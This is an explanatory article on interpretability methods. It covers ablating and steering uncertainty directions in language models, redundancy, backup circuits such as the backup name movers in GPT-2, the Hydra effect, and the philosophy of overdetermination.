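# Do language models use redundant pathways for judgements based on uncertainty, and does removing one direction understate their role?

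## What does it mean to remove a direction from a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It can answer questions, but it can also state how confident it is in an answer, decline to answer, or pass the question to someone else. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, want to know whether an internal signal of uncertainty drives these choices. They look for a direction in the model's activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to an output) that represents this signal, then strengthen or delete that direction and check whether the choices change. Each operation takes one line of arithmetic, but interpreting the result requires some knowledge of how the network works.

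### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights Meta has published, has 80 layers and represents each token with a vector of 8,192 numbers.

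A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens: a head takes input from the vectors of the current token and all earlier ones, and adds its result to the vector of the current token. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector without looking at the others. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running sum as the residual stream, a channel through which all layers communicate. If h₃₉ is a token's vector after layer 39, then

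h₄₀ = h₃₉ + (attention output of layer 40) + (MLP output of layer 40).

Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. The stream can carry many signals at once, since a single head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

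### Stated confidence, abstention and delegation

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. On a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability of the top option or the entropy of the options, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when four options have a quarter each. These measures are called output-based confidence. Verbal confidence is what the model states when a prompt asks how confident it is, either as a number or as a phrase such as "almost certain".

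A model's stated confidence can differ from its output-based confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares both on the same questions. In that paper, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 in 292 of 296 valid replies on the test MMLU-Pro, so its stated confidence varied too little to separate good answers from bad ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that the model's internal activations explained a substantial part of the variation in verbal confidence that token probabilities left unexplained. A direction fitted to output-based confidence may therefore not be the one that determines the stated number.

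Abstention (declining to answer) and delegation (handing the question to another agent) are decisions. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, where a system assesses its own performance, from control, where it acts on that assessment. A clinical system that says "I don't know" and so sends the case to a doctor uses both monitoring and control.

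How confident a model should be before answering depends on the penalty for being wrong. A prompt in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for "ABSTAIN". If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − λ(1 − p). Answering is therefore better than abstaining only if p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is one half for λ = 1 and four fifths for λ = 4. An intervention that makes a model abstain more often may have lowered its confidence or raised the threshold it uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats abstention as a two-stage process in which a policy acts on a confidence signal.

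*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces the Delegate Game. The model sees how a teammate did on earlier questions, then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible. It is not asked to rate its confidence. Ackerman measured the entropy of each model's answers beforehand and controlled for surface cues of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length. The partial correlation between entropy and the choice to answer or delegate reached almost 0.5 in the best model. The output probabilities cannot guide this choice, because the final layer produces them. If the model uses a related signal, that signal must arise earlier in the network, and a behavioural correlation can't be used to locate it.

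### Concepts as directions

Researchers look for concepts along arbitrary directions in the stream because the architecture gives no special role to any one of the stream's thousands of numbers. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. A direction is a vector v of length one. The dot product h·v (multiply matching entries, then add) measures how much of v a vector h contains, and is called the component of h along v.

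The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The survey notes that simple linear methods can detect and manipulate many concepts, but that some features lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces.

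The simplest way to find a direction is a difference in means. Researchers record the residual stream at the same layer and token position for questions on which a model is sure and questions on which it is unsure. They average the vectors within each class, then subtract the sure average from the unsure one. In a toy model with only two numbers per token, the average might be (7, 1) on sure questions and (13, 9) on unsure ones. The difference is (6, 8), which has length √(36 + 64) = 10, so the unit direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). The component along v is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 for the average sure question and 15 for the average unsure question.

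A second way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that learns to read a property from activations. A logistic regression, for instance, converts a weighted sum w·h into a probability, and the weights w, scaled to length one, are a direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, compared methods on positive and negative words in the small model GPT-2. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The directions from the difference in means and the logistic regression had a similarity of 0.99 with each other, and each had a similarity of about 0.01 with a random direction.

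Such agreement is not guaranteed when data are scarce. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) fitted directions in Llama-3.3-70B on each half of a set of 100 prompts. The two difference-in-means directions had a similarity of 0.82. Another method, which penalizes large weights, separated the classes about as well, but its two directions had a similarity of only 0.29. With 50 examples and 8,192 dimensions, quite different directions can classify about equally well, so we can't tell from the classification score which of them the model relies on.

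The model may rely on none of them. A successful probe shows that information is present, but Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that the model uses it. Finding out what the model uses requires an intervention. Jalal-Kamali's probe predicted, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87, how the 70B model would respond to a prompt, where guessing gives 0.5. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on the activations of a much smaller model that had produced none of the responses. Much of what the probe picked up was therefore a property of the prompts, which any competent model would represent.

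### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. In the toy model, an unsure question with h = (5, 15) has a component of 3 + 12 = 15 along v. With α = 5, the vector becomes (5 + 3, 15 + 4) = (8, 19) and the component rises to 20. With α = −10, the vector becomes (−1, 7) and the component falls to 5, the level of a typical sure question.

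Directional ablation deletes the component:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

For the same question, ablation gives (5, 15) − 15 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−4, 3). The component along v is now −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, and everything at right angles to v is unchanged. Steering shifts every input by the same amount, which preserves the differences between inputs. Ablation instead subtracts each input's own component along v, so that component becomes zero whether or not the model is sure of the answer.

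Zero is not always a neutral value, though. In the toy model sure questions average 5 and unsure ones 15, so a component of 0 lies beyond the sure end of the range. Deleting the direction would erase the differences between questions and, at the same time, push all of them towards "sure". A variant avoids this by setting the component to its average m:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + mv.

If the two classes are equally common, m = 10, and the example becomes (−4, 3) + (6, 8) = (2, 11). The component no longer depends on the question, but it stays at an ordinary level. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same argument about entire activations in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They argue that zero has no special meaning there, so the average is a slightly more principled replacement. Replacing an entire activation with its average is called mean ablation. It removes much more than the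 directional variant does. In the toy model, it would replace every vector with (10, 5), which would also remove whatever else the vector held at that point.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting the output of one MLP with the saved version. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP output carries information about the landmark. Because the prompts are otherwise alike, the test does not detect information they share, such as the language and the fact that the answer is a place. One can also patch only the component along v. If the unsure question above is given a typical sure question's component, 5, its activation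 becomes (−4, 3) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1, 7). Patched values come from the model's own runs, so they tend to disturb it less than zeros or a very large α would.

### One layer or all, one token or all

Each formula applies to one vector, but a model has a vector for every token at every layer, so the experimenter has to choose among them. Jalal-Kamali's experiment shows a common choice. The prompts were everyday requests with a mildly unkind or otherwise awkward premise, and Llama-3.3-70B responded to 42 of the 100 with a clarifying question or a similar sidestep instead of a substantive answer. Jalal-Kamali took the difference in means between these cases and the rest, using the vectors at layer 40 for the last token before the reply, then steered the model by adding this direction at every token position, but only at layer 40. On 50 test prompts, the model sidestepped 40% of the time without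 steering, 0% at α = −12, 50% at α = 3 and 86% at α = 12. The typical vector at that layer has a length of about 12, so the largest additions were about as long as the vector itself.

Deleting a direction at one layer is not enough, because later layers keep adding to the stream. If the component at layer 40 of the toy model is deleted, leaving (−4, 3), layer 41 still receives the rest of that vector and, through its attention heads, the vectors of earlier tokens. If these contain related information, the layer may output (3, 4), which changes the stream to (−1, 7) and brings its component along v back to 5. Jalal-Kamali therefore removed the layer-40 direction at all 80 layers. This is possible because every layer writes to the same stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out that a direction determined at one layer can therefore be analysed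 as a direction of the whole stream. Sidestepping fell from 21 to 9 of 50 prompts, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data were swapped. Deleting a random direction instead gave 19 and 23, so the effect did not come from damage that any deletion would cause.

The choice of tokens matters just as much. Tigges and colleagues had the model Pythia-2.8b classify film reviews as positive or negative, using reviews that it normally got right. Deleting the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Deleting it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but the model had gathered information there from the preceding words. A small effect from deletion at a few positions may therefore only mean that the signal was also present at other positions.

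### Sufficient and necessary

A signal is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. Steering tests for sufficiency, ablation tests for necessity, and patching can test for either. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying from the corrupted run into the intact one shows which are necessary to maintain it.

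Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. In the first, a component C becomes active if A or B is active. Restoring A alone brings C back, so A is sufficient, but removing A alone changes nothing because B still activates C. In the second, C needs both A and B, so removing A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring C back. Transformers contain both types of circuit, and some also show self-repair, where later components partly make up for what was removed.

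In practice, necessity and sufficiency both come in degrees. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it. Applied to Jalal-Kamali's counts, the formula gives 1 − 9/21 = 0.57 for one half of the data and 1 − 5/23 = 0.78 for the other, so removing the direction eliminated most of the behaviour but not all of it. Kumaran and colleagues found partial effects of both kinds when they studied verbal confidence in Gemma 3 27B. When they replaced the tokens of the model's answer with averages, its stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original vector at a single position just after the answer brought back part of the confidence. In otherwise intact runs, mean ablation at the same position partly disrupted the confidence reports.

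Changing a model's behaviour by steering along a direction shows that later layers respond to that direction, but Barez and colleagues caution that steering can work through pathways the model does not ordinarily use for the behaviour. Ablation can also mislead, because setting a component to zero can push the output one way, as it did towards "sure" in the toy model. And in a circuit that needs only A or B, removing one of them can leave the output unchanged, so ablation can miss a component that contributes to it.

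In Jalal-Kamali's experiment the two tests agreed, since adding the direction produced the behaviour and deleting the direction removed most of that behaviour. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* identifies directions in the same model that are associated with uncertainty in its answer logits. Adding one of these directions may change a judgement strongly even if deleting it changes the judgement little.

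## Why can a concept survive the removal of one direction?

A model can keep a behaviour after losing one signal if another signal supports the same behaviour. A toy model with two numbers shows the logic. Let a and b be two readings of uncertainty, both 1 on a hard question and 0 on an easy one, and let the model abstain if

a + b > 0.5.

On a hard question the sum is 2, so the model abstains. If a researcher deletes a by setting it to 0, the sum falls to 1, which is still above 0.5, so the model still abstains. Deleting only b has the same result. Deleting both brings the sum to 0, and the model answers. On an easy question, adding 1 to a raises the sum from 0 to 1, and the model abstains. Someone who tested only a would find that steering has the largest possible effect and ablation has none, even though a is active on every hard question and contributes directly to the decision.

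This is the "A or B" circuit of Heimersheim and Nanda, with a threshold in place of the logical rule. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that tests which restore parts of a corrupted run can recover all the inputs of such a circuit, while tests which corrupt parts of an intact run cannot. It also shows that an explanation needs only one of the inputs to reproduce the model's output, so a researcher who judges explanations by how well they do this could leave out b without noticing.

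*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case where A and B are exact copies of an input and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Three explanations fit the model's ordinary behaviour perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, because the two copies are interchangeable. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which the explanation that uses only B fails to predict. The same intervention on B rules out the explanation that uses only A.

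### The interaction between two removals

Let E be the effect of a removal, here the fall in the rate of abstention on hard questions. The interaction between a and b is

I = E(both) − E(a) − E(b).

In the toy model, E(a) and E(b) are 0 and E(both) is 1, so I = 1 and the effect appears only when a and b are ablated together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) use the same formula for components of real transformers.

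Suppose the model has no threshold and abstains with probability (a + b)/2, which is 1 on a hard question. Removing either reading lowers this probability by ½ and removing both lowers it by 1, so I = 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. In this distributed encoding, each removal has a visible effect, and the two effects add up to the effect of removing both. If the model has a threshold of 1.5 instead of 0.5, it needs both readings to abstain, so removing either one ends abstention and I = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. I is also −1 for a chain in which the model computes b from a and decides from b alone.

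Another variant can look like redundancy without being redundant. Suppose the model abstains if b > 0.5 or a > 1.5. Since a is still 1 on hard questions and 0 on easy ones, a difference in means will find it. Adding 2 to a on an easy question causes abstention, and deleting a on a hard question changes nothing. But a never reaches 1.5 without intervention, so only b determines whether the model abstains in normal use. Deleting b ends abstention, so I = 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.

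| How the model uses a and b | E(a) | E(b) | E(both) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: a + b > 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds a share: probability (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed: a + b > 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Only b matters in normal use: b > 0.5 or a > 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The word "redundancy" can be confusing here because some researchers use it for a negative interaction, where removing two components together has less effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses the word this way for a network trained on single-cell data. Removing two features together had on average 0.74 times the effect predicted from removing each separately, because the removals do overlapping damage. In the toy model, the joint effect is larger than the sum because a and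 b give overlapping support.

An interaction of zero for a pair does not rule out redundancy either. If the model has a third copy, c, and abstains when a + b + c > 0.5, removing any two of the three still leaves a sum of 1. Every pair then has I = 0, and abstention ends only when all three are removed. Gong and colleagues extend the formula to larger sets by adding and subtracting the effects of removing each subset, which gives an interaction of 1 for the trio. The number of subsets grows quickly with the size of the set, and ten suspected carriers have 1,023 to remove. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this exhaustively for small groups of neurons in pretrained language models.

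### How the choice of measurement changes the answer

Few real models have a sharp threshold, and with a smooth one the interaction depends on which output the researcher measures. Suppose a model has an abstention score L = 8(a + b) − 4 and abstains with probability 1/(1 + e^(−L)). On a hard question L is 12, and the model almost certainly abstains. Deleting a lowers L to 4, where the probability is still 98%. Deleting both lowers L to −4, where it is 2%. Measured by probability, E(a) and E(b) are about 0.02 and E(both) is about 0.98, so I is about 0.95 and the two directions look redundant. Measured by the score, deleting either direction lowers it by 8 and deleting both lowers it by 16, so I = 0 and their effects look additive.

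Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this. The interaction is zero wherever the later computation is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, and its largest possible size grows with the curvature of that computation. Other researchers had compiled transformers from hand-written programs as test cases for interpretability methods. For 99 of 129 programs, the interactions were zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A method can therefore do well on those test cases without handling redundancy.

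The replacement value matters too. If half the questions are hard, the average of a is 0.5. Replacing a with this average gives a sum of 1.5 on hard questions and 0.5 on easy ones, so the model's choices stay the same. Replacing both readings with their averages gives a sum of 1 on every question, so the model abstains on all of them. A researcher who counted abstentions only on hard questions would conclude that even the joint ablation did nothing. The loss appears in the difference between the abstention rates on hard and easy questions, which falls from 1 to 0. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with ones from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

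The difference between the effects of adding a signal and removing it is an interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of corrupting a component in an intact run equals the effect of restoring it in a corrupted run, plus an interaction with everything that bypasses the component. In the toy model, giving an easy question the value of a from a hard one has an effect of 1, while giving a hard question the value of a from an easy one has an effect of 0. The interaction between a and the rest of the model is therefore −1. It is negative, unlike I, because redundancy reduces the effect of removing a alone.

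The residual stream carries earlier information past every component of a transformer. How much this bypass matters in practice varies widely. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each of the two effects. The correlation between the rankings was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ in one word, but 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. The interaction also grew with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. A large steering push and the deletion of a modest component can therefore have different effects because of curvature alone, even if there is no second copy of the signal.

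### Standing copies and silent backups

In the toy model both readings are active all the time. A network could get the same protection from a backup that stays silent until it is needed. Let u be 1 on a hard question and 0 on an easy one, let a = u as before, and let

b = u(1 − a).

On a hard question, a is 1 and b is 0, so the sum is 1 and the model abstains. If a researcher deletes a, b rises to 1 and the model still abstains. Deleting only b changes nothing, and deleting both ends abstention. These effects are the same as with two standing copies, and I is again 1. The two designs differ only in the activity of b, which stays at 1 after a is removed if b is a standing copy, but rises from 0 to 1 if b is a backup.

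A probe can detect b if it is a standing copy, which differs between hard and easy questions in the intact model, but not if it is a silent backup, which is 0 on both. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, in the output's sensitivity to it, and in the effect of ablating it alone, so no score built from these quantities can distinguish the two. They propose removing the main component first, then measuring how much the effect of ablating each candidate increases. In the toy model, removing b has an effect of 0 while a is present and 1 once a is gone. For an output that is a single number, this increase equals I.

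Backups can also be partial. Suppose the output is a + b and the backup replaces 70% of what is lost, so b = 0.7u(1 − a). Removing a then lowers the output by 0.3, removing b does nothing, and removing both lowers the output by 1. Removing a alone does reveal an effect, but the effect is less than a third of what a contributes in the intact model. Some attention heads in GPT-2 have partial backups like this.

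The timing of a deletion also matters if the backup is silent. Suppose the model writes *a* at layer 20, the backup writes *b* at layer 30 if *a* is missing, and the decision depends on the stream at layer 40. Deleting *a* from layer 20 onwards activates the backup, so the model still abstains. Deleting *a* only from layer 35 onwards is too late to activate the backup, so *b* stays at 0 and the model stops abstaining, which means the narrower deletion has the larger effect. With two standing copies, neither deletion would change the choice.

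### When two directions are really one

The toy model treats a and b as separate quantities that a researcher can delete one at a time. If both are components of the same vector, this needs more care. Let u₁ and u₂ be two directions at right angles, at the same layer and token, and suppose that the uncertainty signal s always appears along both:

h = s·u₁ + s·u₂.

This looks like a signal with a spare copy, but the vector only ever moves along the diagonal v = (u₁ + u₂)/√2. Its component along v is √2·s, and deleting that component gives

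h − √2·s·v = s·u₁ + s·u₂ − s(u₁ + u₂) = 0.

Deleting v removes both copies. A difference in means would find v, since the average hard question differs from the average easy one by equal amounts along u₁ and u₂. Two directions that always vary together at the same place in the model act as one direction, so the second copy doesn't protect the concept from removal.

The same reasoning explains why removing single neurons can be misleading when removing a direction is not. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that separates function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing what this unit wrote to the stream changed the model's next-word predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a measure of information. The paper attributes this to many units carrying the same feature, and recommends deleting the feature's direction to remove it from all of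 them at once. This works only if the units share that direction, because the same information written along other directions would remain.

### Which copies escape a deletion

Part of a copy can survive the deletion of v if the two readings, a and b, vary separately. If a is 1 and b is 0 on some question, the vector is (1, 0) in terms of u₁ and u₂, and deleting v leaves (0.5, −0.5). Later layers that use only the sum a + b then receive 0, because the sum is the component along v multiplied by √2. The toy model's rule would therefore not survive this deletion if a and b were in the same vector. But an MLP can contain separate neurons for a and b, each of which passes on only positive values. Together they would still pass on 0.5, half of the original signal. Deleting v at every layer and position would not remove the remaining vector, because it is at right angles to v.

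Another copy of the concept may be at a different token or layer. If it uses the same direction, deleting that direction at every token and layer removes it. The deletion also has to happen between the attention heads and the MLP within each layer, or the MLP can read the signal and rewrite it along another direction before it is removed. A copy that uses a different direction in another layer survives if the model computes it independently, for instance from the words of the question, but disappears if the model computes it from the deleted signal.

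A difference in means may also miss the signal. Suppose that a component x is 0 on easy questions, and on hard questions is +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Its average is 0 in both classes, so the difference in means is 0 along this direction. But if two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), their outputs add up to 1 on every hard question and 0 on every easy one. Deleting some other direction throughout the model leaves x intact. Even an erasure that provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept can leave information that a nonlinear classifier recovers.

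Finally, the data used to find the direction may not reveal the copy. Suppose a responds to unfamiliar names and b to long chains of reasoning. If the questions differ only in how familiar the names are, b has the same average in both classes, and the difference in means points along u₁ alone. On a new question with an unfamiliar name and a long chain of reasoning, deleting u₁ leaves b intact, even if the deletion covers every layer and position. More varied data could reveal b, although a single difference in means might still combine a and b into one direction.

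Deleting a direction at all layers and positions therefore removes every copy of the concept along that direction, plus anything the model computes solely from those copies. Independent copies along other directions survive, whether they were already present or appear only after the deletion as backups.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Removing something to see whether an effect disappears is the but-for test that courts use to decide whether B would have happened without A. In David Lewis's standard account (1973), one event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this test along with a weakness well known to philosophers, which is that it fails when the cause has a substitute.

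In one of Mueller's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and shatter it. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under the but-for test. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it has the same structure as two standing copies of a concept. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes overdetermination as ubiquitous in both biological and artificial neural networks.

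Preemption occurs when one cause stops another from acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins, where the second would have fired if he had not seen the first shoot. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example closer to machine learning, in which a lender refuses Alice because of her gender and never checks her credit. Had her gender been different, the lender would have checked her credit, found it was bad and refused her anyway. Both examples match the silent backup, because the second cause would act only if the first were absent.

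Lewis's solution was to trace a chain of events. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second has already decided not to shoot, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. In the toy model, this corresponds to deleting a at layer 35, after the backup has stayed inactive. The solution fails if Suzy's rock hits the bottle just before Billy's would. No event on her rock's path makes a difference to whether the bottle breaks, because Billy's rock would break it anyway. In 2000 Lewis proposed that a cause influences whether, when or how its effect occurs. Measuring the score L as well as the decision follows a similar idea, since deleting a lowers the score even when the model still abstains.

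Later definitions of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, keep the but-for test but apply it with some other variables held fixed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions. The two older ones allow a variable to be held at a value it did not actually have. With two copies, a and b, both present, one can hold b at 0 and then remove a. The model stops abstaining, so a counts as a cause, and by symmetry so does b. The modified version only allows variables to be held at their actual values. With b held at 1, the model abstains with or without a, so a alone is not the cause. The cause is the pair, and a and b are each part of it.

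When b is a silent backup, a is a cause in its own right under the modified definition, because abstention ends if a researcher deletes a while holding b at its actual value of 0. One can run this test on a network by deleting a while patching in b's value from the intact run. The philosophical distinction between a cause and part of a cause thus corresponds to a measurable difference between two designs that respond identically to every removal.

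Causation can also come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1 divided by one more than the number of changes needed to make it decisive. A voter for the winner in a 6–5 election is fully responsible for the result, but one in an 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6, because five other votes would have to switch first. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Suzy and Billy each have a responsibility of 1/2 for the broken bottle. By the same rule, each of two standing copies has a responsibility of 1/2 for abstention, and each of three has 1/3, even though deleting any one of them has no effect.

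Andreas and Guenther (2022) remove the information about whether the effect occurs and then ask whether it follows from the cause, rather than asking what happens when the cause is absent. Overdetermination is not a problem for this test, because setting a to 1 is enough to make the toy model abstain, with or without b. The test is closer to steering than to ablation, but it also requires that the cause actually occurred, a condition that steering can violate. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites earlier work in which patching changed a model's behaviour through a direction that the undisturbed model did not use.

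Mueller recommends ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is not. A component counts as a candidate cause if either intervention changes the behaviour. This test would identify a as a candidate cause in the toy model, but it would also do so in the variant where a matters only above 1.5. Mueller also recommends searching over sets of components, and rejects the objection that a simpler search is worth missing a few causes. Some kinds of information may be more likely than others to have several copies, in which case single ablations would systematically miss those kinds.

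When Mueller wrote, it was unclear how often this happens in large language models. Researchers had documented preemption, in the form of backup components, but not groups of components that were all active at once and each sufficient for the same effect. Mueller expected that several causes of one effect would usually add up, so that each would make a measurable difference by itself. Mueller also cautioned that methods that erase a concept by deleting directions might miss early information or a preempted copy if they intervene at a single layer. However, the argument mainly concerns neurons and attention heads, and Mueller considered it unclear how far it applies to such methods.

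## Do transformers have backup circuits?

Researchers came across backup components in a language model while checking whether they had found every part of a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They called this task indirect object identification. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded the logit of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

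### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

The last step of the circuit depends mainly on three name mover heads, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10. They attend to names earlier in the sentence and copy the name they attend to into the residual stream at the final token, which raises that name's logit. Other heads detect that "John" occurs twice and shift the name movers' attention away from it, so the name movers copy "Mary".

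To check that they had not missed any copies of these heads, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This kept the output consistent with the grammar but removed information about the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured again which heads wrote to the output, other heads had taken over the copying. They picked the eight with the most influence and called them backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of the eight worked much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the repeated name more strongly.

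Gong and colleagues repeated the removal in 2026 and found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. They also removed the name movers and the eight backups together, which had 1.9 times the effect of removing each group separately and adding the results. This positive interaction is expected if one group can stand in for the other.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, which forces a network to learn to work with parts missing. Researchers could test this suspicion because developers train many language models without dropout.

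### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested such a model, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. Their method relies on a distinction between two ways of measuring what a component does.

The direct effect of a component is what it writes towards the output itself. The logits are a weighted sum of everything in the final residual stream, apart from a rescaling step, so one can calculate how much of a token's logit comes from one head or layer. This is also how much the logit would fall if the component disappeared and every later component kept its original output. The total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the component and lets the later layers respond to the altered stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap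 between the two:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the component's direct effect).

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for 0.3 of the missing 0.5, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of whatever they would have built from its output. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and then recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, ablating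 the attention heads of layer 18 made the attention heads of layer 20 contribute far more to the right answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

The compensating response was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response. Compensation was incomplete at every layer after layer 13, so ablation still had an effect, but a much smaller one than the direct effect implied. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for the compensation.

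The growth of later attention layers accounts for only part of the 70%. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the token that the model is about to predict, and they lower it less when a layer that promotes this token is removed. In the earlier layers most of the response came from attention, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs lowering the logit less. The best-predicted cases of self-repair therefore involve weaker suppression of the answer and no new support for it.

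### Copy suppression

Opposition of this kind also occurs in single attention heads. Wang and colleagues had noticed two heads in GPT-2 small that consistently lowered the logit of the right name, and speculated that these heads hedged the model's predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the more important of the two, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", the early layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

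The same mechanism produces self-repair. The name movers predict "Mary", a word that has already appeared, so the suppressing heads lower its logit. Removing the name movers leaves these heads with less to suppress, so they lower the logit less and it recovers. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all the heads downstream of the name movers, and found that the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

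The backup name movers work differently, because the name movers' output makes them attend less to the names. Without that output, they attend to the names more and copy them. This is a concrete example of the silent backup in the toy model. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit for "Mary" changed most of the backup heads very little, so they mostly respond to something else, which McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify.

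### Partial and noisy repair on ordinary text

Tests on names and facts cover a narrow range of text, and McGrath and colleagues had ablated entire layers. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads from Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of its own training text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the resulting change in the correct next token's logit (the total effect) with the head's direct effect. Many heads in the later layers had a total effect well below their direct effect. They found the same in other models, including versions of GPT-2 and Llama.

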